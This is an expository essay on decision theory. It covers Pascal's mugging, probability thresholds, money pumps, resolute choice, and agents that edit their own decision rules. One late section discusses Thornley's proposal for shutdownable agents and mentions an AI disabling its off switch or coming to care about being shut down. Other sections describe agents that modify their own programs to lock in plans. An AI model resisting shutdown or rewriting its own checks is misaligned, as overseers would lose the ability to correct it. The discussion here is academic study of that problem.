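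*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and have utility functions over everything they will ever perceive. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined. Such an agent has no basis for choosing between handing over its wallet and refusing, because neither option has a higher expected utility.

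Designers could avoid the proof's conclusion in several ways. De Blanc questions the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions, which he compares to caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family. Designers could also have the agent consider fewer hypotheses or give it a utility function that no program can compute. For example, if utility is the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's perceptions, it is unbounded, but every policy has a finite expected utility. De Blanc suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest solution.

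Tail truncation also avoids the problem of expected utilities that don't converge. Capping utility at the levels where the best and worst thousandth of the distribution begin leaves a finite range, so every option has a value. *Anti-Pascaline agent* gives non-convergence as one reason for a rule of this kind. But the agent can't use ordinary expected utility to break ties between options that don't have one.

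De Blanc's result depends on the agent's probabilities, so it does not show that unbounded utility is inconsistent in itself. Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) goes further and argues that if utility is unbounded, we probably have to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. A version of the St. Petersburg game shows the difficulty. It offers a 1/2 chance of 3 happy days, a 1/4 chance of 9, a 1/8 chance of 27, and so on. An agent that values days at a constant rate would trade any of these prizes for an even chance of nothing or the next prize up, since the next prize is three times as large.

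Making all these trades at once gives a new lottery with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of 9 days, a 1/8 chance of 27, and so on. It should be better than the original because each trade replaced a prize with something better. But it is also the original lottery without the 3-day prize, so it should be worse.

This contradiction requires a stronger principle than ordinary independence, that improving every prize in an infinite lottery improves the lottery. Kosonen reports a proof by Russell and Isaacs that such a principle rules out an endless sequence of outcomes, each at least twice as good as the last. Continuity also fails here, because if the coin lottery is infinitely valuable, so is any chance of playing it, and no mixture of the lottery with nothing is exactly as good as one happy day.

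A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* replied that the problem comes from combining unbounded utilities with the wrong probabilities. If extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely, every expected utility is finite. Expected utilities also stay finite when the agent mixes finitely many of its lotteries or updates on evidence that had a positive probability. This defense requires the agent's probabilities to fall quickly enough as the stakes rise, which is also what it needs to resist the mugger.

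### Lower probabilities for larger claims

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason for probabilities to fall in this way. If 3^^^^3 people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide what happens to all the rest. Someone with no other information should therefore think that their own chance of being in that position is about 1 in 3^^^^3. This is the leverage penalty, and it cancels the size of the mugger's threat. If the story is otherwise plausible with probability p, and N lives are at stake, the expected number of lives saved by paying is roughly

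p × 1/N × N = p

so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky pointed out that probabilities this low seem to make evidence useless. In his example, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) for five dollars. He snaps his fingers, and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. Someone who had assigned a probability below one in a googolplex to the offer being genuine should apparently still be sure it is bogus.

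Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, shows why:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Evidence that doubles the odds of a claim provides one bit. Raising odds of one in a googolplex to even odds takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits. A person who received 10 million bits every second for a century would get only about 3 × 10¹⁶ bits, even if every bit supported the stranger's claim. The same penalty would make someone reject a well-confirmed scientific theory because it implied that we could affect enormous numbers of people.

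The penalty also depends on who is reasoning. A bystander who overhears the offer has no special power over anyone, so the penalty might not prevent her from believing the stranger, even though it prevents the person he is talking to from doing so. Kosonen adds that a mugger can avoid the penalty by offering to extend the victim's own life. Having great influence over your own future is much less surprising than having it over a googolplex of strangers.

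Some people would refuse the mugger even if they accepted his odds. One of Armstrong's readers said he wouldn't pay $100 for a one-in-a-googolplex chance of any reward, even if he knew those were the exact odds. Under a rule that lowers the probability of large rewards, such an offer can't arise, but his reason for refusing is that he doesn't care enough about the reward.

If the agent went further and gave the mugger's claim a probability of exactly zero, no evidence could change its mind, because zero odds stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. Had it started at 10⁻¹⁶ instead, evidence that was 10²⁰ times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false would have raised the odds to 10,000 to 1 in the mugger's favor. A discounting rule avoids this problem if the agent uses its real probabilities to learn from evidence and sets the small ones to zero only when it calculates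 what to do.

Kosonen also considers giving probability zero only to the St. Petersburg game and its variants, to avoid the paradoxes of infinite lotteries. She finds this ad hoc, because probabilities should depend on evidence, not on which beliefs make decisions easier. This approach also wouldn't help against the mugger, since his offer has only finitely many outcomes.

Probabilities of zero also cause the dominance problem in Monton's dart example, where a prize for hitting one exact point adds nothing to a game's expected utility. The philosopher Alan Hájek suggested using dominance to break such ties, but Kosonen shows that doing so violates continuity. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, so that an endless run of heads is possible but has probability zero. Option A pays $10 if the coin always lands heads, B pays $1 if it does, and C loses $10 for certain. Dominance ranks A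 above B, and B above C. Continuity then requires some mixture of A and C to be better than B. But A's possible $10 adds nothing to the expected payoff, so any chance of C makes a mixture's expected payoff negative. Every mixture is therefore worse than B, whose expected payoff is zero.

An expected-utility maximizer that adds dominance as a separate requirement, as Monton proposed, therefore no longer satisfies all four axioms.

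### The clash with independence

A threshold changes how the agent combines utilities and probabilities, without changing either. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and the agent can choose between a 0.0015 chance of 10,000 units and 5 units for certain. The probability is above the threshold, so the agent values the gamble at 15 and takes it. Now suppose the agent receives whichever option it chooses only if a fair coin lands heads.

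| Offer | Long shot | Sure gain |
|---|---|---|
| Received for certain | 0.0015 × 10,000 = 15 | 5 |
| Received only on heads | 0.00075 chance, ignored: 0 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Expected utility if received only on heads | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The coin halves both chances, so the long shot's chance falls below the threshold and the agent switches to the other option. This violates independence, because the coin mixes both options with the same third option (nothing) in the same proportion. Tail discounting and tail truncation produce the same reversal, although under tail discounting the long shot is only narrowly better in the first choice, by 5.01 to 5.

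No assignment of utilities can explain both choices. Suppose getting nothing has utility 0, the sure gain has utility a, and the large prize has utility b. If the agent maximizes expected utility, its first choice requires 0.0015b to be greater than a. Its second requires 0.5a to be greater than 0.00075b, which means that a is greater than 0.0015b. These two conditions contradict each other, whether or not utility is bounded.

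Kosonen identifies the conflict with independence as the basic problem for probability discounting, since mixing gambles can push the probability of any outcome below the threshold. Defenders can point out that people who make Allais's choices also violate independence, and many of them see nothing irrational in doing so. But the conflict matters in practice if the agent can choose again after the coin lands, because it may then want to change its plan.

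### Timid, reckless or intransitive

Giving up expected utility does not by itself yield a satisfactory treatment of small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a person who has one year left to live. The devil offers her ten happy years instead, with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 trades, she has given up her year for a chance of about 2 in 10²² of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

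She has three ways to respond:

- She can be reckless and accept every trade, which means that a tiny enough chance can always be worth taking if the prize is large enough.
- She can be timid and refuse some trade, which means that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it.
- She can have intransitive preferences, so that each trade is an improvement but the final gamble is worse than the year she started with.

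Bounded utility makes her timid. If she values n years at n/(n + 1,000,000), she accepts nine trades and has a 99.1% chance of a billion years. She refuses the tenth, because a billion years are already worth more than 99.9% of the maximum.

Naive discounting with unbounded utility also makes her timid, but much later. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, she accepts 6,904 trades and exchanges her year for a 0.1% chance of 10⁶⁹⁰⁴ years. She then refuses the next trade, however much the devil offers, because it would take her chance just below the threshold. Kosonen reports Beckstead and Thomas's complaint that no threshold excludes all and only the objectionable gambles. A much lower threshold, such as Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion, lets her give up her year for an even smaller chance. A vague threshold might make the change at the boundary less abrupt.

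Timidity also conflicts with the idea that distant events we can't affect are irrelevant to our choices. Suppose one option creates 1,000 happy lives with probability 0.9, and another creates 10 with probability 0.01, in a different state of the world. The first is clearly better. Now add a distant planet that, whatever we choose, will have 10 happy lives in the state where the first option would succeed. Counting everyone, the first option gives a 0.9 chance of 1,010 lives and the second a 0.91 chance of 10. If the planet is irrelevant, the first option must still be better, so a large enough increase in the prize makes up for a slightly lower chance. Repeating the argument with larger numbers leads to recklessness.

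A timid agent can reject this argument by denying that distant events are always irrelevant. Kosonen reports a result by Russell that makes this denial easier to accept. Reducing every possible payoff of a lottery by one life makes the lottery worse. If distant events are irrelevant, reducing two lotteries in this way, one nearby and one far away, should make the world worse. Yet Russell found two St. Petersburg games for which this leads to a contradiction. Each game pays 2, 4, 8 or more lives, and its reduced version pays 1, 3, 7 or more with the same probabilities.

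But the two reduced games can be linked by a coin flip. Whichever way the coin lands, one game yields one life and the other yields one less than twice what an original game would have yielded, so their total always equals that of the two original games. The principle that distant events are irrelevant therefore fails for some infinite lotteries. Someone could still accept it for finite lotteries, but would need a reason to treat finite and infinite lotteries differently.

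### Does refusing a bet reveal a lower utility?

In *Anti-Pascaline agent*, Armstrong proposes a form of tail truncation that the agent applies to the results of a whole plan. One reader objected that designers who want the agent to refuse a bet should give it a different utility function. In his example, the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and the agent can give up 1 unit of utility for a 1-in-2,000 chance of a prize worth 4,000 units. The agent refuses, even though the chance has an expected value of 2 units. The reader argues that a designer who approves of this refusal values the prize at less than 2,000 units, so the figure of 4,000 must be wrong.

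The reader suggested that Armstrong wanted the rule either because he didn't trust the agent's probabilities or because the utility function didn't represent his values. Armstrong seemed to accept the second explanation, so the reader argued that he should build an agent that maximized what he did value.

Another reader appealed to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate." On this definition, someone has unbounded utility only if, for any odds, some prize would persuade them to bet. The mathematician Robert Aumann used a similar argument for bounded utility, which *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes. If utility were unbounded, then for any probability above zero, some prize would be good enough that a person would give up a long and happy life for that chance of it. Few people would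 do so at every probability. (The paper notes that this doesn't rule out infinite utility, because a long and happy life could itself be infinitely valuable, with nothing better to exchange it for.)

Armstrong replied that people don't have utility functions. They have desires, moral sentiments, and preferences about those preferences, such as wanting to treat the happiness of similar beings similarly. Counting each additional happy life as much as the last naturally leads to an unbounded utility function. He thought people's values are fairly solid for everyday events and much more tentative in extreme cases. He intended his rule to follow the simple function as far as possible while reducing the risk of doing so. The rule also limits utility, but the limit depends on probability, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

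The first reader was not persuaded. He argued that people who really had unbounded utility would be horrified to miss an enormous gain just because it was improbable, so those who are happy with the rule must value something else. The second reader agreed that people don't literally have utility functions, but thought their refusal to act on extremely small probabilities shows that a bounded function fits them best.

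The objection works against a single refusal but not against the agent's choices as a whole, because a utility for the large prize low enough to explain the choice the agent made after the coin was added would be too low to explain the one it made before. Armstrong answered that once the agent has chosen a plan, it is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer for the capped function. But the cap depends on the plan. A prize of 10,000 counts in full when its probability is 0.0015 and adds nothing when its probability is 0.00075, so the agent uses different utilities to compare the two.

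Armstrong's unbounded numbers can still have a definite meaning. A designer could find them by asking what prize the agent would need to be offered at even odds to match 1 unit for certain, then what prize would match 2 units, and so on. The threshold makes no difference at even odds, so the scale can continue upward without limit. But a prize that scores 4,000 on this scale scores less than 2,000 when the designer measures it by the agent's refusal of a 1-in-2,000 chance of getting it. The two methods would have to agree for an expected-utility maximizer.

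Armstrong can therefore keep his utility function, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem no longer justifies averaging it, because his agent violates independence. He needs some other reason for the agent to calculate expected utility above the threshold and ignore it below. Designers who instead lower the utilities, as his critics suggest, don't need a separate rule, but they have to decide in advance how much the best possible outcome is worth.

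## How a probability threshold leads to inconsistent plans

An agent with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 prefers a 0.0015 chance of 10,000 units to a sure 5 units, but switches to the 5 units if it will receive its choice only when a fair coin lands heads. This violation of independence need not harm the agent if it faces the two choices on separate occasions. It becomes a problem when the agent makes one choice before the coin lands and the other after.

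Suppose the coin toss is at noon. On tails the agent gets nothing. On heads it gets 5 units, which it may then swap for the long shot. In the morning, the agent values a plan to keep the 5 units at 2.5 and a plan to swap them at zero, so it plans to keep them.

At noon the coin lands heads. The long shot is now above the threshold and worth 15, so the agent swaps. It knew in the morning that the coin might land heads and what it could then do, and its utilities and threshold have not changed. For an expected-utility agent, the coin toss halves the value of both options, so it would have planned to swap and then done so.

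### Paying for protection against oneself

A money pump is a series of offers, each acceptable to the agent at the time, that leaves it worse off for certain. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. He requires the agent to know all the offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be irrational. Kosonen turns one of his pumps against probability thresholds. With prices filled in, it runs as follows:

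1. In the morning the agent holds a ticket that pays 5 units on heads and nothing on tails.
2. An exploiter offers to replace it with a ticket that pays 4 units on heads and costs 1 unit on tails. This is the same ticket with a fee of 1 unit, except that it allows no later swap.
3. If the agent refuses and the coin lands heads, the exploiter offers to swap the 5 units for the long shot.

The agent reasons backward from the last offer. It knows that it would take the long shot after heads, so refusing the first offer would leave it with a 0.00075 chance of 10,000 units, which it values at 0. The replacement ticket is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5, so it pays the fee. It ends up with 4 or −1, but would have had 5 or 0 if it had refused both offers. The exploiter could have charged anything up to 2.5.

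Kosonen holds that the agent cannot defend itself by saying that it could never really have had 5 or 0 because it would have accepted the second offer. The argument is an objection to the preferences that would have made it accept. The agent is paying to prevent its own choice.

The same preferences can lead the agent to avoid free information. Suppose there is no exploiter, and the agent can choose either before the toss or after seeing the result. If it chooses before the toss, it takes the 5 units on heads, which is worth 2.5. If it waits, it will take the long shot, which is worth 0 by its morning calculation. It would therefore pay not to see the result before choosing.

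### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

The agent in the money pump foresees its later choice and takes it as given. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, and there are two main alternatives.

A naive agent starts on the plan that looks best without considering whether it will follow through. In the pump above, it refuses the first offer because it intends to keep the 5, but after the coin lands heads, it changes its mind and takes the long shot. It pays nothing, but it ends up following a plan that it considered worthless in the morning.

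Kosonen shows that lack of foresight does not protect the agent if the exploiter reverses the offers. The agent now starts with a ticket for the long shot on heads, which it values at 0. The exploiter offers to exchange it, for 1 unit, for a ticket that pays 5 on heads. The naive agent sees a plan worth 1.5 and pays. After heads, it wants the long shot back, and the exploiter exchanges the tickets again. The agent loses 1 unit however the coin lands, since it ends up with its original ticket after heads and gets nothing for its payment after tails. The exploiter could also charge for the second exchange, because after heads the agent would pay almost 10 units to replace an option worth 5 with one worth 15.

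A resolute agent makes a plan and follows it, even if it would now choose differently without the plan. It refuses both offers in the first pump and keeps the 5.

| Type of agent | Starts with 5 units on heads | Starts with the long shot on heads |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses the fee, then takes the long shot | Pays 1 for the 5, then swaps back |
| Sophisticated | Pays 1 to rule out the swap | Refuses, because it would swap back |
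| Resolute | Pays nothing and keeps the 5 | Pays 1 for the 5 and keeps it |

Only the resolute agent avoids both pumps. In the second it pays 1 unit, but it gets 5 units on heads, which it could not have had without paying. The philosopher Edward McClennen, who proposed resolute choice, thought of it as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) raises the question of whether people are psychologically capable of it. It also notes that the right choice at any stage can depend on parts of the plan that are no longer reachable. A program therefore cannot find a resolute plan simply by solving the last choice first and working backward.

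In the coin example, the resolute agent keeps 5 units after heads instead of taking an option it values at 15, because of how the plan looked when tails was still possible. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational. The plan made sense before the toss, but tails is no longer possible, and the agent is acting against its own preference. His argument relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which says that the rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Someone who rejects that principle can still hold that being resolute is rational.

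Kosonen uses a version of the pump that involves losses to show that resolve has a worse consequence for an agent with a threshold. Suppose the agent will gain 1 unit unless an event with a 1 in 500 chance occurs. If it occurs, the agent must choose between nothing and a gamble with a 49% chance of losing a million units and a 51% chance of gaining 1.

The agent takes nothing if it faces this choice directly, but it plans to gamble if it decides in advance. The chance that the rare event happens and the gamble then goes wrong is 0.002 × 0.49 = 0.00098, just below the threshold, so the agent ignores that possibility. It therefore expects to gain 1 unit for certain if it plans to gamble, and only 0.998 on average if it plans to take nothing. If the event occurs, a resolute agent will follow its plan and accept a 49% chance of losing a million units to gain one. It would do the same if the loss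 were a billion. Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory could recommend this.

People who make Allais's choices can also escape the money pumps by being resolute. Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities cannot escape this way, because of what they would have to be resolute about. Judging similar choices together, as Smith and Monton recommend, does not help either, since her pumps do not depend on repeating one kind of offer.

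She also considers a narrower rule, under which the agent never pays for a plan that it could keep for free. This rule defeats the first pump, but the exploiter can start the agent with the long shot and offer it two tickets that pay 5 units on heads, one for 1 unit that allows a later swap and one for 2 units that doesn't. The agent knows it would misuse the swap, so it buys the more expensive ticket, which it values at 0.5, and pays twice the necessary price without breaking the rule.

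A related weakness involves only a single choice, so no method of planning deals with it. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 units, subject to a preliminary draw that has a one-in-a-million chance of canceling the gamble. The draw lowers the total chance to just below the threshold, so the agent values the gamble at nothing and would pay 9 units to skip the draw. Kosonen considers this less damaging than her other money pumps, since the agent gets a slightly better chance in return.

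### Small risks that add up

The agent's plans can go wrong even if nobody exploits it. Suppose a driver regularly has the chance to overtake on a narrow road. Each overtaking saves time worth 1 unit but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, which is a loss of 1,000,000 units. The expected loss is 100 units, so an expected-utility agent stays in its lane. A driver who ignores risks with a probability below 1 in 1,000 overtakes.

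Applying the threshold afresh to each decision in this way is case-by-case application. Over 10,000 overtakings, the chance of at least one crash is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so the driver will probably crash, having ignored the danger every time. Unlike the offers at Isaacs's wheel, where the losses were certain to catch up with the agent, these risks are independent, and the driver finds out after each one whether it was safe.

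The driver could instead apply the threshold once, to the results of a complete plan (whole-policy application). If all crashes count as one outcome, ten overtakings have a combined risk of about 0.09996%, just below the threshold, and eleven have a risk of about 0.11%, so the best plan by this standard is to overtake exactly ten times.

Whether the driver follows the plan depends on how it treats its later choices. After one safe overtaking, that risk is in the past. A naive driver then makes a new plan with room for ten more, and does the same after each overtaking, so it never reaches the end of its plan. A resolute driver stops after ten. A sophisticated driver that knows it will have 10,000 opportunities foresees that it will be unable to resist the last ten, because it will ignore their combined risk. Any earlier overtaking would push the total above the threshold, so it passes up the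 first 9,990 and takes the last ten.

A series of bets can shrink the chance of winning, just as it can increase the risk of losing. In a case that Kosonen calls Discounter's Ruin, an agent ignores only chances below 1 in 100. It accepts a bet with a 1% chance of winning $10 and a 99% chance of losing a cent. If it wins, it stakes the $10 on a 1% chance of $10,000, and if it wins again, it stakes that on a 1% chance of $10 million. Each chance is just large enough to count. Together, though, the bets give the agent a near-certain loss of a cent in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million, which is far below its threshold. By adding rounds, an exploiter can make the final chance as small as they like.

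### Making a plan stick

An agent that can modify itself can stick to its morning plan without willpower, by editing its program that morning so that its successor keeps the 5 units if the coin lands heads. Without the edit, it would want to swap them after seeing heads. By its morning calculation, the edit raises the value of its prospects from 0 to 2.5 units, so it has reason to give up anything less than 2.5 units to make the edit.

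Philosophers who discuss human choice distinguish binding oneself with such an edit from being resolute. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens free or tied to the mast, and Gustafsson counts the rope as an additional option. A money pump still harms someone without a rope, even if someone else has one. Gustafsson also notes that an exploiter can make the extra option expensive. If the edit costs more than the exploiter's fee, the agent is better off paying the fee.

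The cost of an edit limits the fee an exploiter can charge. If the edit costs 0.1 units, the agent will reject any fee above 0.1, because changing its own program gives the same protection for less. For a computer program with access to its own code, the cost might be very small, and so would the exploiter's profit.

Gustafsson has another objection to avoiding the pump by changing one's preferences. If an agent has to change its preferences to escape exploitation, he argues, then its original ones were irrational, which is what the money-pump argument is meant to prove. For predicting how machines will behave, this supports the view that a threshold applied case by case is not reflectively stable, because the agent has a reason, by its own present standard, to stop its successor from choosing after heads as the agent itself now would.

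The edit prevents the agent from taking the long shot after heads, which an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would take. So the edit does not make the agent more like such a maximizer in every respect. The agent would also use an edit to commit itself to the gamble with a 49% chance of losing a million units. Kosonen notes that an agent with a threshold would lock in that choice beforehand if it could, even if it rejected resolute choice. Self-modification lets the agent do this, which can make its choices consistent but reckless.

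### Is there pressure to maximize expected utility?

In *Closest stable alternative preferences* (2015), Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the anti-Pascaline agent, considered what happens to such agents over time. He called it "almost a theorem" that an expected-utility maximizer is stable under self-modification, given many caveats, such as that no other agent cares about its internal structure. He thought the converse was somewhat stronger. An agent that does not maximize expected utility is under pressure to turn itself into one that behaves as if it does, because otherwise it can lose resources for no gain.

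On his account, the pressure on an agent to change its program ranges from none, if it expects to make only one decision, to a great deal, if it expects to make trillions of related ones. In the coin example, an agent that expects to meet the exploiter once loses 1 unit, which may not justify an edit. If it expects a million such meetings, a general change to its program could save it a million units.

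But an agent with a threshold may ignore losses that an expected-utility maximizer would act to prevent. Suppose it sees a 1 in 2,000 chance of ever meeting an exploiter, who would take 1,000 units from it, and it could protect itself by giving up 0.01 units. The expected loss is 0.5 units, fifty times what it would give up for protection. Because the probability is below its threshold, the agent ignores the danger and leaves its program unchanged. The threshold can therefore prevent its own removal, as long as the trouble it causes seems unlikely enough.

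The result of this pressure is also less certain than Armstrong's claim suggests. He described two idealized agents that could cope with it. One remembers its past decisions and departs from its preferences whenever following them would complete a money pump. The other makes a single choice, which he called an "ultra choice", among all possible ways of responding to whatever it might observe. He noted that violations of independence need not matter when an agent has only one choice to make.

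An agent that makes an ultra choice with a threshold avoids the coin pump, but no utility function that depends only on final outcomes fits its behavior. It takes the long shot over 5 units when offered the choice outright, but keeps the 5 units when the same choice follows a coin toss it planned for. A utility function could fit this behavior if the value of 5 units depended on the history that led to them. But Everitt and colleagues showed that any policy is optimal for some utility function of that kind, so pressure to maximize expected utility would then be little more than pressure to have a policy. If utility depends only on final outcomes, money pumps create pressure toward expected utility only if the agent also accepts that past possibilities are irrelevant, a principle on which Gustafsson and the defenders of resolute choice disagree.

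Maximizing expected utility does not make an agent safe either. Kosonen points out that agents with unbounded utilities are also vulnerable to money pumps, because they violate versions of independence that cover infinitely many outcomes. A long series of choices can also hurt them even when those choices are consistent. In a dialogue that opens her thesis, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every fifty years. Heads would create an enormous number of happy planets, while tails condemns everyone on Earth to fifty years of torment. The chance of even one heads in all 20 million tosses is less than one in a googolplex, but Satan makes the prize large enough to make up for this. Pascal accepts every time and considers it the right decision. Here an agent that expects many related choices has some reason to wish it did not maximize expected utility, although it would not think so if it judged by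 its own utility function.

### Keeping a rule that ignores some probabilities

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes making artificial agents permanently ignore certain probabilities so that they don't resist shutdown. Such an agent would have preferences only between trajectories (possible lives) of the same length. Together with some further conditions, this implies that it maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for a longer or shorter time. Suppose the agent could give up 1 unit of utility to disable its off switch, raising its chance of a long life from 50% to 90%. It would ignore the change in probability, count only the lost utility, and leave the switch alone.

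An agent like this has incomplete preferences, meaning that it sometimes neither prefers one of two options nor regards them as equally good. Thornley compares it to someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either one. She might swap mint with chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint. She would then have a flavor she likes less than the one she started with, though neither swap went against her preferences. Agents that noticed this danger might fill in their missing preferences and then begin to care when they are shut down.

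Petersen argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences need not accept sure losses. Such an agent can follow a rule against choosing an acceptable plan that is worse than another acceptable plan available earlier. If it has swapped mint with chips for pistachio, it will not then swap pistachio for plain mint. Petersen proves that agents who reason backward with this rule avoid sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty. Naive agents can use the rule too, provided the probabilities of events don't depend on what the agent plans to do after them.

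Petersen argues that such a rule would not gradually fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences when the agent knows what choices it may face, even though each choice constrains later ones. When unforeseen options turn up, the rule can fill in these gaps only to a limited extent, however many choices the agent makes.

These results concern completeness, so they do not protect an agent with a threshold from Kosonen's pumps. Petersen's rule settles choices on which the agent has no preference, and it never requires the agent to choose against a preference. After the coin lands heads, an agent with a threshold definitely prefers the long shot, at 15 against 5, so the rule does not apply.

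Thornley relies instead on resolute choice, which extends to preferences of this kind. An agent that makes plans and sticks to them can avoid the money pumps and keep its incomplete preferences. Gustafsson may be right that this is irrational, but Thornley replies that an agent's designer needs only for resolute choice to be possible, which it plainly is. So long as designers can train agents to be resolute, money pumps give the agents no reason to complete their preferences. This argument does not rule out other reasons for change. Thornley focuses on shutdown and sets aside the broader demands that designers might place on how an agent modifies itself. Designers may also have reason to drop the rule, since *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that solutions of this type greatly reduce an agent's performance.

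If designers can build a resolute agent, it can also keep a threshold and refuse to pay the exploiter. But resolve is less attractive here, because it commits the agent to the 49% chance of disaster. Thornley's agent ignores only the probabilities of living longer or shorter, whatever their size. An agent with a threshold can ignore any danger in advance if the occasion for it is rare enough, and a resolute one will then go through with its plan when the occasion arrives.

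## What rule an agent would give its successors

An agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold can make its later choices fit its plans by changing the program that will make them. It could keep, raise, lower or delete the threshold. Its decision depends first on whether it compares these options by plain expected utility or ignores small probabilities in this comparison too.

### Two ways to judge the same edit

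An agent that ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 could lower that threshold so that its successor will pay 1 unit for a 1-in-2,000 chance of 10,000 units. The two standards can differ on whether it should, depending on how many such offers the agent expects.

| Offers expected | Chance of at least one win | Value of the edit by plain expected utility | Value by the agent's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
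| 1 | 0.05% | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.099975% | 8 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.14993% | 12 | 11.99 |

Two offers fall just short of the threshold under the agent's own rule, so the agent counts only their cost. Three offers pass it, which gives the agent almost as much reason to make the edit as an expected-utility maximizer would have.

The standard the agent uses to judge edits to itself depends on where its programmers put the threshold. If they put it only in the routine that chooses outward actions, and a separate routine judges edits by plain expected utility, the agent would delete the threshold, just as a realistic agent would delete a rule that made it explore at random. If every choice goes through the threshold, including choices about edits, the theorem on goal preservation does not apply, and we have to work out which edits the rule would lead the agent to make.

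### Armstrong's truncating agent

Stuart Armstrong worked this out for the form of tail truncation he proposed in *Anti-Pascaline agent*. His agent chooses once among complete policies, and for each policy M it calculates two limits:

- max(M) is the lowest number for which the chance of getting at least that much utility is no more than ε.
- min(M) is the highest number for which the chance of getting at most that much utility is no more than ε.

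The agent counts any utility above max(M) as max(M) and any utility below min(M) as min(M). It then picks the policy with the highest average of these adjusted utilities.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and a policy yields 10,000 units with probability 0.0004, 100 with probability 0.0016, and otherwise nothing. The chance of getting at least 100 is 0.002, which is too high to ignore. The chance of getting more than 100 is 0.0004, which is below ε, so the cap is 100. (Strictly, the numbers that meet the condition are those above 100, but the effect is the same.) The policy is worth 0.002 × 100 = 0.2 units to this agent, compared with an ordinary expected utility of 4.16.

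An agent that can make this choice has no reason to want a different rule. Any successor it builds will carry out some policy, and the agent has already found the policy its rule ranks highest.

But no real agent could evaluate every possible policy in enough detail. Armstrong expected that a more limited version would be unstable, and he examined a simple case in which an agent builds a successor that applies the threshold afresh to each decision. The original agent can choose only the successor's threshold. Armstrong proved that the best choice can be lower than the original's threshold, higher or the same, depending on what the successor will encounter. Successors therefore won't necessarily turn into ordinary expected-utility maximizers over time, as they would if each agent always chose a lower threshold than its own.

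### Seven worlds

His proof consists of examples in which the successor can buy coupons. A coupon pays 1 unit with some small probability and costs ε² units. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the price is a millionth of a unit, which matters only when the agent would otherwise be indifferent.

| World | What the successor can buy | Chance of winning if it buys everything | Original's best plan | Successor's threshold |
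|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | One coupon with a 0.75ε chance | 0.75ε | Refuse | Can stay at ε |
| W2 | One coupon with a 1.5ε chance | 1.5ε | Buy | Can stay at ε |
| W3 | Two coupons with a 0.75ε chance each | About 1.5ε | Buy both | Must fall below 0.75ε |
| W4 | A coupon with a 1.5ε chance, but only half the time | 0.75ε | Refuse | Must rise to at least 1.5ε |
| W5 | Half the time, a 1.5ε coupon; otherwise, a 1.5ε coupon that pays 2 | 1.5ε | Buy either | Can stay at ε |
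| W6 | Half the time, a 0.75ε coupon; otherwise, a 1.5ε coupon that pays 2 | 1.125ε | Buy either | Must fall below 0.75ε |
| W7 | Half the time, a 0.75ε coupon; otherwise, a 1.05ε coupon that pays 2 | 0.9ε | Refuse either | Must rise to at least 1.05ε |

In W3, with ε at 0.001, each coupon has a 0.00075 chance of winning. The chance that at least one of the two wins is

1 − (1 − 0.00075)² ≈ 0.0015

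which is above the threshold. The original therefore wants both coupons. A successor with the same threshold would look at them one at a time and refuse each, so the original has to give it a lower one. (In his summary, Armstrong names W2 as the world that calls for this, but the calculation gives W3.)

In W4, the successor has a half chance of being able to buy a coupon that wins with probability 0.0015. Before knowing whether the offer will come, the original puts the chance of winning at

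0.5 × 0.0015 = 0.00075

and ignores it. Once the offer has come, a successor with the same threshold would see a chance of 0.0015 and buy. The original can prevent this by raising the threshold.

When prizes differ in size, the original agent may count only part of the larger one. If the successor buys every coupon it can in W5, it has a 1.5ε chance of winning at least 1 unit but only a 0.75ε chance of winning 2. The original therefore caps the value of the 2-unit prize at about 1 unit. It still prefers that the successor buy the coupon for that prize, because without it the chance of winning anything would fall to 0.75ε.

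Every coupon in the seven worlds is worth far more than its price under plain expected utility. An agent that judged successors by that standard would want them to buy every coupon, and would never need to raise its threshold.

The original has little at stake in W4 because the coupon is almost free. If the price were 0.001 units instead of a millionth of a unit, a successor with the original's threshold would still buy the coupon, since it would value it at 0.0015 units. The original gives the prize no weight, so it would see a 50% chance of losing 0.001 units, an expected loss of 0.0005 units. In practice, the gain from correcting the threshold might be too small to justify the effort of finding the right one.

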